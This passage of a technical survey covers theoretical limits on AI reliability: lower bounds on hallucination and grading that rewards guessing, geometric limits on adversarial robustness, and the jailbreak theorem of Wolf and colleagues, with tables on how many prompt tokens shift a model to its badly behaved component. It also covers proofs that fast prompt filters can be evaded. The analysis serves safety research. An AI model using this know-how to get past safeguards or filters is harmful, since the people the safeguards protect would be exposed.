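N is the number of training examples, 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person, and δ measures miscalibration. Suppose there are 100 million examples, each giving somebody's birthday, and 20 million of them concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else. For a calibrated model δ is zero, and the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%. With a million examples in the same proportions, it would be less than 8%, so 20% approximates the bound only when the training set is very large.

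The bound is also nearly the best possible. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*, describes a calibrated model that memorises every birthday in its data and picks a random date for everyone else. It gets 364 in every 365 unseen birthdays wrong, which is about 20% of all questions.

That 20% is an average over questions in the same proportions as the training data, where famous people appear many times. A genealogist who asked the memorising model only about people absent from its training data would get a wrong answer almost every time.

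### Generating and classifying

Kalai and colleagues derive this bound from a more general result, that generating valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors. They imagine a test in which half the statements come from the (error-free) training source and half are random picks from the set E of plausible errors. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement as valid if its own probability of producing that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. If V is the set of valid statements, then:

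generative error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The model can misclassify in two ways. If it accepts a false statement, it produces that statement with probability above 1/|E|, while the same statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the classification error rate. If the model rejects true statements, it gives each of them probability at most 1/|E|, and because there are few of them, their total probability is small. But a calibrated model gives all the rejected statements, true and false, the same total probability as the source does, so the rest of that total must go to false ones.

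No classifier can do better than chance on birthdays that were not in its training data, so the misclassification rate is about 50% and the generative error rate is close to 100%.

The link to classification also brings in causes of error unrelated to rare facts, such as a model badly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one.

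Base models tend to be calibrated because pretraining penalises them for giving low probability to the text that comes next. If a model gave too much probability overall to the statements above the threshold, scaling them all down would reduce the penalty, and δ equals the rate at which the penalty would change. δ should therefore be near zero once training reaches a minimum. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam are consistent with this, since the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

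### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

If post-training can produce a model to which the theorem doesn't apply, the persistence of hallucination needs another explanation. Kalai and colleagues attribute it to how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, may score such an answer lower than a fair answer containing errors.

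In the *Nature* version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The model o4-mini answered nearly every question, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini.

They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This is positive exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t.

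At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2.) Someone who is 80% sure should answer, and someone who is 60% sure should not:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

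Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the choice of methods. They applied a simple safeguard to four models, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic: each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered all four scores (GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42). With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised all four (GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30).

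This shows that the scoring rule can determine whether a safeguard looks like an improvement, but the experiment didn't test whether training models under the new rule would make them hallucinate less. Stating the penalty also didn't make the models decline nearly often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than the zero they would have scored by declining every question. And as the paper acknowledges, people rarely attach a confidence threshold to their questions in ordinary use.

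### What escapes the bound, and what it costs

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. The 2025 preprint describes a system that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

Adding "I don't know" to the training data does not remove the bound by itself, because a calibrated model will say it only as often as it appears in the training texts and guess the rest of the time. To avoid the bound, the model has to abstain more often than that, which makes it miscalibrated. If the memorising model abstained on every unseen birthday, δ would rise to about 20 percentage points and the bound would fall to zero.

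In that example, abstaining loses almost no correct answers, because a random guess at an unseen birthday is right only about one time in 365. But the memorising model recalls everything it has seen, whereas real models recall imperfectly and withhold some answers that would have been correct. The more cautious GPT-5-mini had an error rate 56 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, but its rate of correct answers was also 4.6 points lower.

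Better engineering may reduce this drawback. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten open models just before they produced the first word of a reply, and compared the strongest internal push towards answering with the strongest push towards abstaining. On average, the push towards answering was stronger for 27% of the unanswerable questions, although the same measure distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance. A small add-on that used signals from the parts of the network most involved in the decision made the choice between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more accurate and cut mistaken abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

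Retrieval avoids the lower bound differently, by supplying facts when the model needs them. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a database built only from the training data can help, because the model may not have stored all of that data. An outside source can also supply facts that the training data lack. When the answer is in a document the user has provided, there is no statistical reason for the model to hallucinate, because a checker can compare the reply with the document. But a search can't find a birthday that nobody has recorded, and when a search fails, ordinary grading still rewards a guess. Searching the web also exposes the model to prompt injection, because it processes pages written by strangers.

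Calibration means something different in the bound than in the threshold rule. The bound concerns how often a model produces each statement compared with its training source, while the threshold rule requires the model to estimate accurately whether an answer is right. A model can give up the first kind of calibration by declining far more often than its training texts do, and still judge its own answers well. In practice the two kinds may deteriorate together, as GPT-4's exam results suggest, and the model's probabilities would then be a less useful guide to when it is wrong.

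Miscalibration does not by itself reduce hallucination either, since a model can also be miscalibrated by inventing more. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) argues that the property that forces hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's framework is innovation, which means giving any probability to statements outside the training data. If there are at most K true statements and |U| unseen ones, and all the unseen ones are equally likely to be true, then each is true with probability at most K/|U|. When |U| is far larger than K, nearly everything new that the model produces is false, whether or not it is calibrated. The model can avoid hallucination completely only by never going beyond the training statements.

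The equal-likelihood assumption fails for much of what people ask a language model, although this result, taken literally, would rule out most uses. A model that has learned to add will correctly answer 48,173 + 6 even if that sum appears nowhere in its training data. The framework also counts a true statement as a hallucination if the source of the training data could never have produced it. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on which outputs are false may reduce hallucination in models that continue to innovate.

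### Karpowicz's four properties

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, claims a more general result that doesn't depend on rare facts. According to this result, when a question requires combining pieces of knowledge, no language model can do all four of the following: be truthful, add no information beyond what its knowledge supports, reveal all the relevant knowledge it has, and give the best answer that this knowledge allows.

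Karpowicz describes the parts of a network as bidders in an auction, each with private knowledge and competing to shape the reply. One proof applies the Green–Laffont theorem, a result from economics that, roughly, no scheme for collective decisions can always make honesty the best strategy, choose the best outcome and balance its budget. In another proof, Karpowicz argues that when components report probabilities, combining their reports creates more confidence than their evidence supports. The last proof uses the mathematics of transformers to derive a similar gap between confidence and evidence.

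The auction is a doubtful description of systems in use. Bidders have their own interests and may gain by misreporting, whereas developers train all the parts of a network together to reduce a single loss. Karpowicz calls the auction proof's setting idealised. The transformer proof is about the right kind of system, but it measures excess confidence, and a confident answer may be true. Karpowicz treats hallucination and imagination as mathematically identical and counts a lucky correct guess as a violation.

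In the paper's example, a user asks how certain trade negotiations ended, and the model has information about the talks but not the outcome. It could reply that the two countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it has no information about the result. Karpowicz grants that this reply is truthful and uses the available knowledge, and objects only that users may find it irritating or unsatisfying. User dissatisfaction is a real commercial pressure, but a model that gives such replies has not hallucinated. The theorem is better evidence that no reply is ideal in every respect than that some replies must be false.

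### Detecting hallucinations automatically

Developers might accept a model that hallucinates if another program could reliably catch the errors. Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues studied when such a detector can exist in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. In their framework, the detector knows a countable collection of candidate sets of statements, but not which one is the set of correct statements. It has access to the model, sees more and more examples, and must eventually settle on the right verdict about the model's outputs. They proved that this is possible exactly when a learner could eventually identify the correct set. For most collections, a learner can't do that from correct examples alone.

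As a toy example, suppose the correct statements are either all the whole numbers or only those up to some unknown limit, and a model outputs every whole number. If the examples so far stop at 50, the limit may be 50, and a detector that is right in that case must eventually conclude that the model hallucinates. Then 51 appears, and later 52. If there is in fact no limit, the model does not hallucinate, but someone can choose the order and timing of the examples so that the detector repeatedly concludes that it does.

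One labelled error, such as "73 is incorrect", would show that there is a limit. Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection becomes possible for every countable collection when the detector learns from both correct statements and labelled errors.

The impossibility result applies to few detectors in use, because developers commonly train them on examples that people have marked as wrong. The possibility result is closer to practice, but it puts no limit on how many labelled examples a detector will need. It is therefore consistent with Kalai and colleagues' result, in which unseen birthdays remain impossible to classify even though labelled errors are available. An unlimited supply of labels would eventually include any particular birthday, but a finite training set leaves some out.

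### Missing information and missing algorithms

The checker in Rice's theorem has a program's complete text but lacks an algorithm that always draws the right conclusion from it. Kalai and Vempala's bound arises from missing information, and unlimited computing power would not reveal an unrecorded birthday. Limiting the model to finite memory and finite inputs therefore means that Rice's theorem no longer applies, but it leaves the statistical bound unchanged. Adding a document that mentions the birthday supplies the missing information but does not affect whether Rice's theorem applies.

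Rice's theorem gives no probabilities and involves no distribution of inputs. The statistical bound, by contrast, applies to a model trained on a particular amount of data and can rise or fall by degrees. An auditor with access to the training data can count the facts that appear only once and estimate δ by comparing samples of the training text and the model's output. This gives a lower bound on the failure rate of a calibrated base model for questions like those in its training data. Once post-training has made the model miscalibrated, the auditor has to subtract the new δ, and the bound may disappear.

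## Geometric bounds on resistance to adversarial examples

An adversarial example usually lies very close to an input that the model classifies correctly. Several researchers have proved that, for certain kinds of data, every classifier, whatever its design, must have errors this close to most of its inputs. Their proofs use *concentration of measure*, a property of high-dimensional spaces. If inputs have many dimensions and are spread widely enough, almost all of them lie close to any set that isn't tiny, including the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Real pictures probably aren't spread widely enough for the proofs to apply.

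### Distances in high dimensions

A computer stores a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, the image is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and a small change to the image moves the point a short distance.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, start with the simpler case of a sphere of radius 1. The northern hemisphere covers half the surface. Adding everything within a distance of 0.1 of it raises the coverage to 55% on an ordinary sphere, and to more than 99% in 1,001 dimensions. This happens because the squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1, so when there are 1,001 coordinates, each is typically only about 0.03. Height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so nearly every point is close to the equator.

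Of all sets covering half the surface of a sphere, a hemisphere gains the least area when widened by a given distance, by Paul Lévy's *isoperimetric inequality*. A proof can therefore use only the size of a classifier's decision regions and ignore their shape, which nobody can describe for a large network.

### The Gaussian calculation

The numbers are easiest to calculate for Gaussian data, where each coordinate comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In 150,528 dimensions, a typical point has length √150,528, or about 388.

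Suppose a classifier is wrong only on points whose first coordinate is above 2.33, which is about 1% of points because the coordinate is normally distributed. Half of all points have a first coordinate above zero, and an attacker can turn any of them into an error by adding at most 2.33 to that coordinate, a change of about 0.6% of the point's length.

Errors with a different shape would be no harder to reach. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Christer Borell proved in 1975, shows that among all sets with a given probability, a set with a flat boundary like this one lies farthest from the other points. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, state it as follows, for an error rate μ below one half and a standard deviation σ:

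median distance to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. The table applies the formula to 150,528 dimensions with σ = 1.

| Error rate | Median distance to an error, at most | Share of a typical point's length |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.8% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 1.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 1.5% |

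For Gaussian data, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a billion increases the maximum possible distance to the nearest error by a factor of only about 2.6. A developer therefore can't get much robustness by making the classifier more accurate, unless they remove every error.

Photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise to single images. The inequality applies exactly to the resulting noisy copies, for any model and any photograph. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves an image by about 5.54. If the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error, which is less than a twentieth of the distance the noise moved them. In the five classifiers they tested, the errors were almost as far from the noisy copies as the inequality allows. *Adversarial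 training*, which means training a model on attacked images, helped mainly by reducing the model's errors on noisy images.

The inequality guarantees nothing about the clean photograph to which the noise is added. For clean images, the evidence comes from experiments, in which the nearest errors were roughly as far away as they would be if the boundary were flat.

### Theorems for every classifier

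The Gaussian result is a special case of a theorem in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018). For any distance b, let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half of all inputs. In a concentrated space, α(b) falls quickly as b grows. By the theorem, if a classifier's error rate is above α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error.

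To prove this, suppose that at least half of all inputs were farther than b from every error. By the definition of α, all but at most α(b) of the inputs lie within b of this half. The errors make up more than α(b), so at least one of them lies within b of an input in this half, which contradicts the assumption. The inputs within b of an error therefore make up more than half of the total, so the definition applies to them as well. If the attacker can move inputs a further distance b₂, all but at most α(b₂) of the inputs are within reach of an error.

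Mahloujifar and colleagues list many spaces that are concentrated in this sense. One consists of inputs with independent features, where the distance between two inputs is the number of features that differ. With 10,000 such features and a 1% error rate, changing about 230 features is enough to turn roughly half of all inputs into errors. This result relies on the features being independent, which neighbouring pixels in a photograph and words in a sentence are not.

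A classifier that makes no errors escapes this theorem. Shafahi and colleagues remove that exception by counting an attack as successful if it gives the image any label other than the original image's true class. They scale colour values to lie between 0 and 1, so that all images lie in a cube of volume 1. With two or more classes, the classifier must assign at least one of them no more than half the cube. The other classes then cover at least half, and widening their region by a distance ε leaves out a volume of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε). An image in the chosen class is safe only if it lies in the part left out. If the class is nowhere more than U times as dense as a uniform spread over the cube, then:

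share of the class misclassified or within ε of another label ≥ 1 − U × e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrected a misprint in the exponent of the published theorem. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also gives bounds that hold for classifiers with no ordinary errors.

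Whether the bound is informative depends on U. For attacks of size ε = 10, which Shafahi and colleagues use in their illustrations, the bound remains above zero until U reaches about 10^138. In 150,528 dimensions, even a class spread evenly over a box with sides 99.7% as long as the cube's exceeds that density, so the theorem implies nothing about it. Photographs of a single kind of object surely fill much less of the cube, because most of the cube consists of images that look like static.

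Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, since the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how distance is measured. They also prove that a large number of dimensions does not by itself make adversarial examples inevitable. Enlarging pictures of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged relative to the size of the image. Ordinary classifiers do become easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but the theorem implies that this is due to their training.

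A classifier that can answer "I don't know" may also escape the theorem, because it can leave most of the cube unlabelled. But an attacker can still push ordinary images into the unlabelled region, forcing the classifier to abstain on images it would otherwise have labelled correctly. With hallucination, by contrast, the developer decides how much coverage to give up for accuracy.

### Measurements on real images

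*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) made an early version of the argument, using artificial data, and gave a reason to doubt that it explains the behaviour of real classifiers. If real classifiers were already as robust as their error rates allow, they could become more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors. But adversarial training had made some of them more robust without reducing their ordinary errors.

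Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated how vulnerable classifiers of real images must be because of concentration. They searched for a region that contained a given share of the images and gained as few more as possible when widened by the size of the attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. They found a region that contained 14% of the images before widening and 29% afterwards. A classifier that was wrong in exactly this region would therefore have an error rate of 14% ordinarily and 29% under attack. The leading trained classifier had a similar ordinary error rate, 13%, but its error rate under attack was 53%.

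Concentration can therefore explain at most 29 of those 53 percentage points. The gap was much smaller on handwritten digits, where the estimate was 8% and the trained classifier's figure was 11%. However, these estimates describe regions, and there may be no practical way to train a classifier whose errors fall only in the region the search found.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) develops this objection. If the data form two well-separated clusters, errors are most robust on the far side of a cluster, where any sensible classifier would be right. Zhang and Evans therefore required the errors to fall on images that people find ambiguous, using a version of CIFAR-10 that records how human judgements were divided. For classifiers with at least 8% ordinary error, this lowered the estimated limit on accuracy under attack from 90% to 82%. The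 best model at the time reached 66%.

The lower limit is more realistic but less general. Zhang and Evans set the required ambiguity to match the errors of existing robust classifiers, so a future classifier that made different kinds of errors could exceed 82%. They also found that when one robust classifier abstained on the 2% of images that people found most ambiguous, its accuracy under attack on the rest rose from 59.5% to 60.4%.

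Small changes to a picture rarely fool people, who are classifiers too. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, use this to argue that natural images must break the assumption behind the impossibility theorems. They prove that if some classifier is robust to changes of size ε, then at least one class must have nearly all its images in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. They call such data "concentrated", but concentration of measure requires data that are spread out, so we use Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' term, *localised*.

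Localisation alone does not guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small region. But Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes are also well separated. This classifier assigns each class its own region plus a margin of width ε around it. The result doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, which apply only to data without such dense regions. It also doesn't give developers a general method for finding the regions from a limited number of examples.

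Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how localised classes are in photographs of seeds and food and in AI-generated images. They drew the smallest box they could around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images varied. For seed images of 96 by 96 pixels, which have 27,648 dimensions, the average box had a volume of about e^(−2.91 × 27,648). With classes this localised, Shafahi and colleagues' bound is uninformative unless the attacker changes nearly every colour value by almost its full range. Real attacks needed changes of about 1% of the range or less. The boxes are probably too small, since each class of seeds had only 300 original photographs and the researchers generated the rest by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering them. But the volume estimate would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the bound to be informative about real attacks.

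The same researchers found that attacks nevertheless become easier as resolution rises, as the concentration theorems predict. As images grew from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the average squared change needed for a 90% success rate fell by a factor of 6 to more than 20, even for the most robust model at each resolution. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

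There is some reason to think the networks are at fault, rather than high resolution itself. A developer could shrink a 256 by 256 image to 64 by 64 by averaging blocks of pixels, and use a classifier trained on the small images. Averaging never increases the average squared change, so the combined system would resist changes at least as large as the small classifier does, but it would lose whatever accuracy the fine detail provides. Higher resolution therefore does not make robustness unattainable, although it may lead networks to rely on details that an attacker can easily alter.

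Other recent theory has extended the bounds without showing that they apply to photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that, as dimensions increase, forcing a classifier to give one particular wrong label requires hardly more change than forcing any wrong label. Their proof again assumes a limit on U, and also that every label covers some minimum share of the cube. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers a common type of image-recognition network, but only with random weights, and trained weights are far from random. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, concludes that concentration alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

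### Costs in accuracy, size and computation

Even where a robust classifier exists, it may be less accurate, much larger or harder to find. The arguments for these drawbacks are separate from the inevitability theorems and need different assumptions.

Tsipras and colleagues showed that for some learning problems no classifier can be both accurate and robust. In a similar example, a classifier can use one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time and which the attacker can't change, and 10,000 faint clues, each shifted towards the right answer by only 0.03 standard deviations. Averaging the faint clues gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each of them 0.06 standard deviations the other way makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

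The trade-off arises because the most useful information in this example is also the easiest to alter. Whether this is true of photographs is an empirical question, but people can be both accurate and fairly robust, which suggests that it need not be. Adversarial training tends to make current models less accurate on clean images, but Ford and colleagues found that it makes them more accurate on noisy ones.

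The argument about size comes from a "law of robustness" that Bubeck and Sellke published in 2021 for models with smooth numerical outputs. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, extended it to classifiers, whose outputs jump from one label to another. They measure robustness by the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different label. If a model has p parameters and fits n training examples in d dimensions very closely, this distance is at most roughly

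C × √(p/(nd))

where C depends on the data and on how closely the model fits them. With about as many parameters as examples, the distance is at most about C/√d, which is tiny when d is large. Keeping it from shrinking as d grows takes about n × d parameters. For a million images with 150,528 dimensions, that is about 150 billion.

Resistance is still possible under this bound, but it requires many parameters. The proof assumes that the data are concentrated in the original sense, that no available classifier is perfect, and that the model fits its training data better than any available classifier could fit new data. A model that does not fully memorise its training set can avoid the bound. Von Berg and colleagues note that d can be the number of ways in which the images vary instead of the number of pixel values. If that number were 1,000, the same million images would require only about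 a billion parameters.

The argument about computation concerns training. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes learning problems for which a robust classifier exists and the training data contain enough information to identify it. An ordinary, fragile classifier is easy to learn for these problems, but no efficient *statistical-query* algorithm, which learns only from averages over the data, can find the robust one. Theorists constructed these problems to be hard, much like the networks that make alignment checking NP-hard, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs is hard in this way. Still, the result means that a developer can't rely on a proof like Pal and colleagues', which establishes only that a robust classifier exists, to guarantee that training will find it.

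### Differences from Rice's theorem

The geometric theorems limit classifiers themselves, whereas Rice's theorem limits checkers. When their assumptions hold, the geometric theorems apply to a small network, a huge one or a finite table of answers, and unlimited computing power would not help the defender. They depend on the data, unlike Rice's theorem, and don't rule out a robust classifier when the classes are localised and well separated.

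The geometric theorems also go further than a typical worst-case result, because they show that most inputs are near an error and limit how far away it can be. These nearby errors don't raise the failure rate in ordinary use. In the Gaussian example, a change of length 2.33 in the right direction turns half of all inputs into errors. A change of the same length in a random direction typically moves the first coordinate by only about 0.006, so the error rate stays at about 1%.

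An attacker has to find the right direction, and the theorems don't determine how hard that is. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, separates the question of whether a nearby error exists from whether an attack can reach it. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that computational difficulty could prevent attacks in practice.

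## Proofs that jailbreaks cannot be ruled out

The geometric theorems rely on a distance between inputs, but nobody has a comparable measure of how far a harmless request is from a jailbreak. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) starts instead from the probability that a model behaves badly. It proves that, under certain conditions, a prompt of moderate length can bring out behaviour that safety training has made extremely rare.

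### A model as a mixture

Language models learn from polite writers and abusive ones, and they tend to continue a text in the manner in which it began. Wolf and colleagues represent this by splitting the model's probability distribution over texts, P, into a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The weight α is the bad component's share before the model has received any prompt. We can picture a lottery that picks one of two authors, the bad one with probability α, and a reader who has to guess from the text which of them is writing. If the text is one that the bad author would be much more likely to write, the reader should shift towards the bad author. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt s:

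odds of the bad component = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

The model's next sentence comes from the same mixture with these new odds.

Suppose that α is one in a million and each prompt token adds 0.1 to the natural logarithm of the bad component's odds. The logarithm starts at about −13.8, so the odds become even after about 138 tokens. Another 46 tokens raise the bad component's share to 99%.

| Initial weight of the bad component | Tokens to reach even odds | Tokens to reach a 99% share |
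|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 69 | 115 |
| 1 in a million | 138 | 184 |
| 1 in a billion | 207 | 253 |
| 1 in a trillion | 276 | 322 |

If the bad component becomes a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only 69 more tokens, or a few sentences. By contrast, an attacker who could only repeat a request that works one time in a million would need about a million attempts for a 63% chance of success.

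### The theorem

Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Their main theorem has three conditions. The bad component's weight α must be above zero. The bad component's expected score must be at most some negative number γ, whatever text comes before. The two components must also be *distinguishable*, meaning that in text drawn from the bad component, each further sentence adds more than β, on average, to the logarithm of P₋/P₊, however long the text already is.

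If all this is true, then for any ε above zero there is a prompt after which the expected score of the model's next sentence is below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The first term brings the odds to about even, and the other two make the bad component dominate. With the numbers above and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 175 tokens. (Wolf and colleagues count sentences, but the arithmetic is the same.)

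They also show that several common defences increase the amount of text an attacker needs but do not make the attack impossible. If the model generates n replies and returns the best-behaved one, the attacker needs an extra (ln n)/β tokens, which is 46 for 100 replies in the example. Under some further conditions, standing instructions placed before every conversation lengthen the necessary prompt in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text and shift the odds back towards the good component, so an attacker needs more text in total than in a single prompt.

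Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model, but some models now accept a million tokens. At 0.1 per token, a prompt that long could overcome any α above about 10^−43,000.

### Whether real models meet the conditions

Anyone can split a model's distribution into two parts, for example by the sources of its training data. It is harder to ensure that the bad part stays bad and stays distinguishable from the other part.

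If a model misbehaves in one reply in a million, purely at random and whatever the prompt, no prompt can raise that rate. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because no component of it stays bad from one sentence to the next. The theorem therefore requires more than a non-zero probability of bad behaviour. Readers could easily miss this because the paper's abstract claims the result, "within the limits of this framework", for any behaviour with a non-zero probability.

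The two components can also be distinguishable only up to a limit. If they grew so alike that no prompt could add more than 10 to the log odds of a one-in-a-million component, that component's share would never exceed about 2%.

Real language models are probably closer to the mixture than to the random model, since much of their usefulness comes from adapting to what they have just read. Wolf and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 2. They couldn't extract the components from a model, so they used the 13-billion-parameter chat model as the good component and a copy retrained to behave badly as the bad one. For agreeableness, β was about 20 per sentence. Across the behaviours they studied, they estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20, which implies that one to six sentences would make the odds even. In the agreeableness test, the chat model started behaving badly after roughly three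 sentences, as the theory predicted.

The experiment also suggests that an attacker could find the necessary prompts. The proof draws them from the bad component, which isn't accessible in practice, but prompts drawn from the stand-in worked. This makes the theorem more worrying than a typical worst-case result. However, the experiment used Llama 2, a model from 2023, and tested attitudes such as disagreeableness and opposition to immigration. The theorem also concerns only the next sentence, whereas getting a long and technically correct answer to a forbidden question takes much more than changing the model's attitude.

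Wolf and colleagues conjecture, from one of their measurements, that safety training could make jailbreak prompts shorter. β, the shift per token, was about five times higher in the chat model, which had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, than in the model before that training. Suppose that training cut α, the probability of the bad behaviour without a prompt, from one in a thousand to one in a billion but raised β from 0.1 to 0.5. The prompt needed to make that behaviour as likely as not would still fall from 69 tokens to 41.

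None of this implies a high failure rate in ordinary use, because an attacker has to search for the prompts in the theorem. If the bad component starts with a weight of one in a million, then by Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, text drawn from the good component has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of ever raising the bad one to even odds. Users' prompts don't come exactly from the good component, but most presumably resemble its text more than the bad component's.

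### Filters outside the model

Wolf and colleagues' theorem covers a model defended by its training and instructions, and by choosing among its own replies. Companies also put separate filters around their models, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on filters that inspect prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model, and a way of generating harmful prompts for it that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones.

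The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. Cryptographers have several candidates, although nobody has proved any of them secure.

The theorem shows that some models can't be protected by a fast prompt filter. Ball and colleagues built such a model for the proof and acknowledge that it "may exhibit contrived behavior", so the result doesn't establish that any commercial model is of this kind. The Quanta Magazine headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore broader than the result. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) include the condition that the headline omits, "provided the filter is substantially cheaper than the model it guards".

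In the version published as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body without access to a model's internals needs a filter that works for every model, so one counterexample is enough to rule such a filter out. This is a good argument against a regulator who hopes to make unknown models safe with a standard filter, but a weaker one against a company that trains a filter for a model it has built and can inspect.

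The assumption that the filter is much weaker than the model is realistic today. Ball and colleagues note that Meta's largest filter model, Llama Guard 4, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading language models, because a large filter would be slow and expensive. The theorem would not apply if a developer used a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that such a filter would itself need aligning, and that the developer might as well use it in place of the model. But a filter only has to answer "allow" or "block", so an attacker who fools it gets no dangerous information from the filter itself.

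A developer may also filter the model's answers. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about these output filters, which applies even if the filter runs for longer than the model. However, the theorem concerns harms that are hard to recognise in the answer, such as the subtly discriminatory consequences of a business plan. They acknowledge that filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Controlled tests are needed to measure how often real filters stop expert attackers.

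### The logical form of the proofs

Another proof is closer to the undecidability results. In June 2026, NIST announced that Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of its taxonomy of attacks, had used the reasoning behind Gödel's incompleteness theorems to prove that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The claim can only apply to systems that must answer some requests, since a guardrail that blocks everything would block every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show attackers how to find the prompts, and Vassilev again recommends continual testing to make attacks too expensive.

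The four results make claims of different forms:

| Result | For every … | there is … |
|---|---|---|
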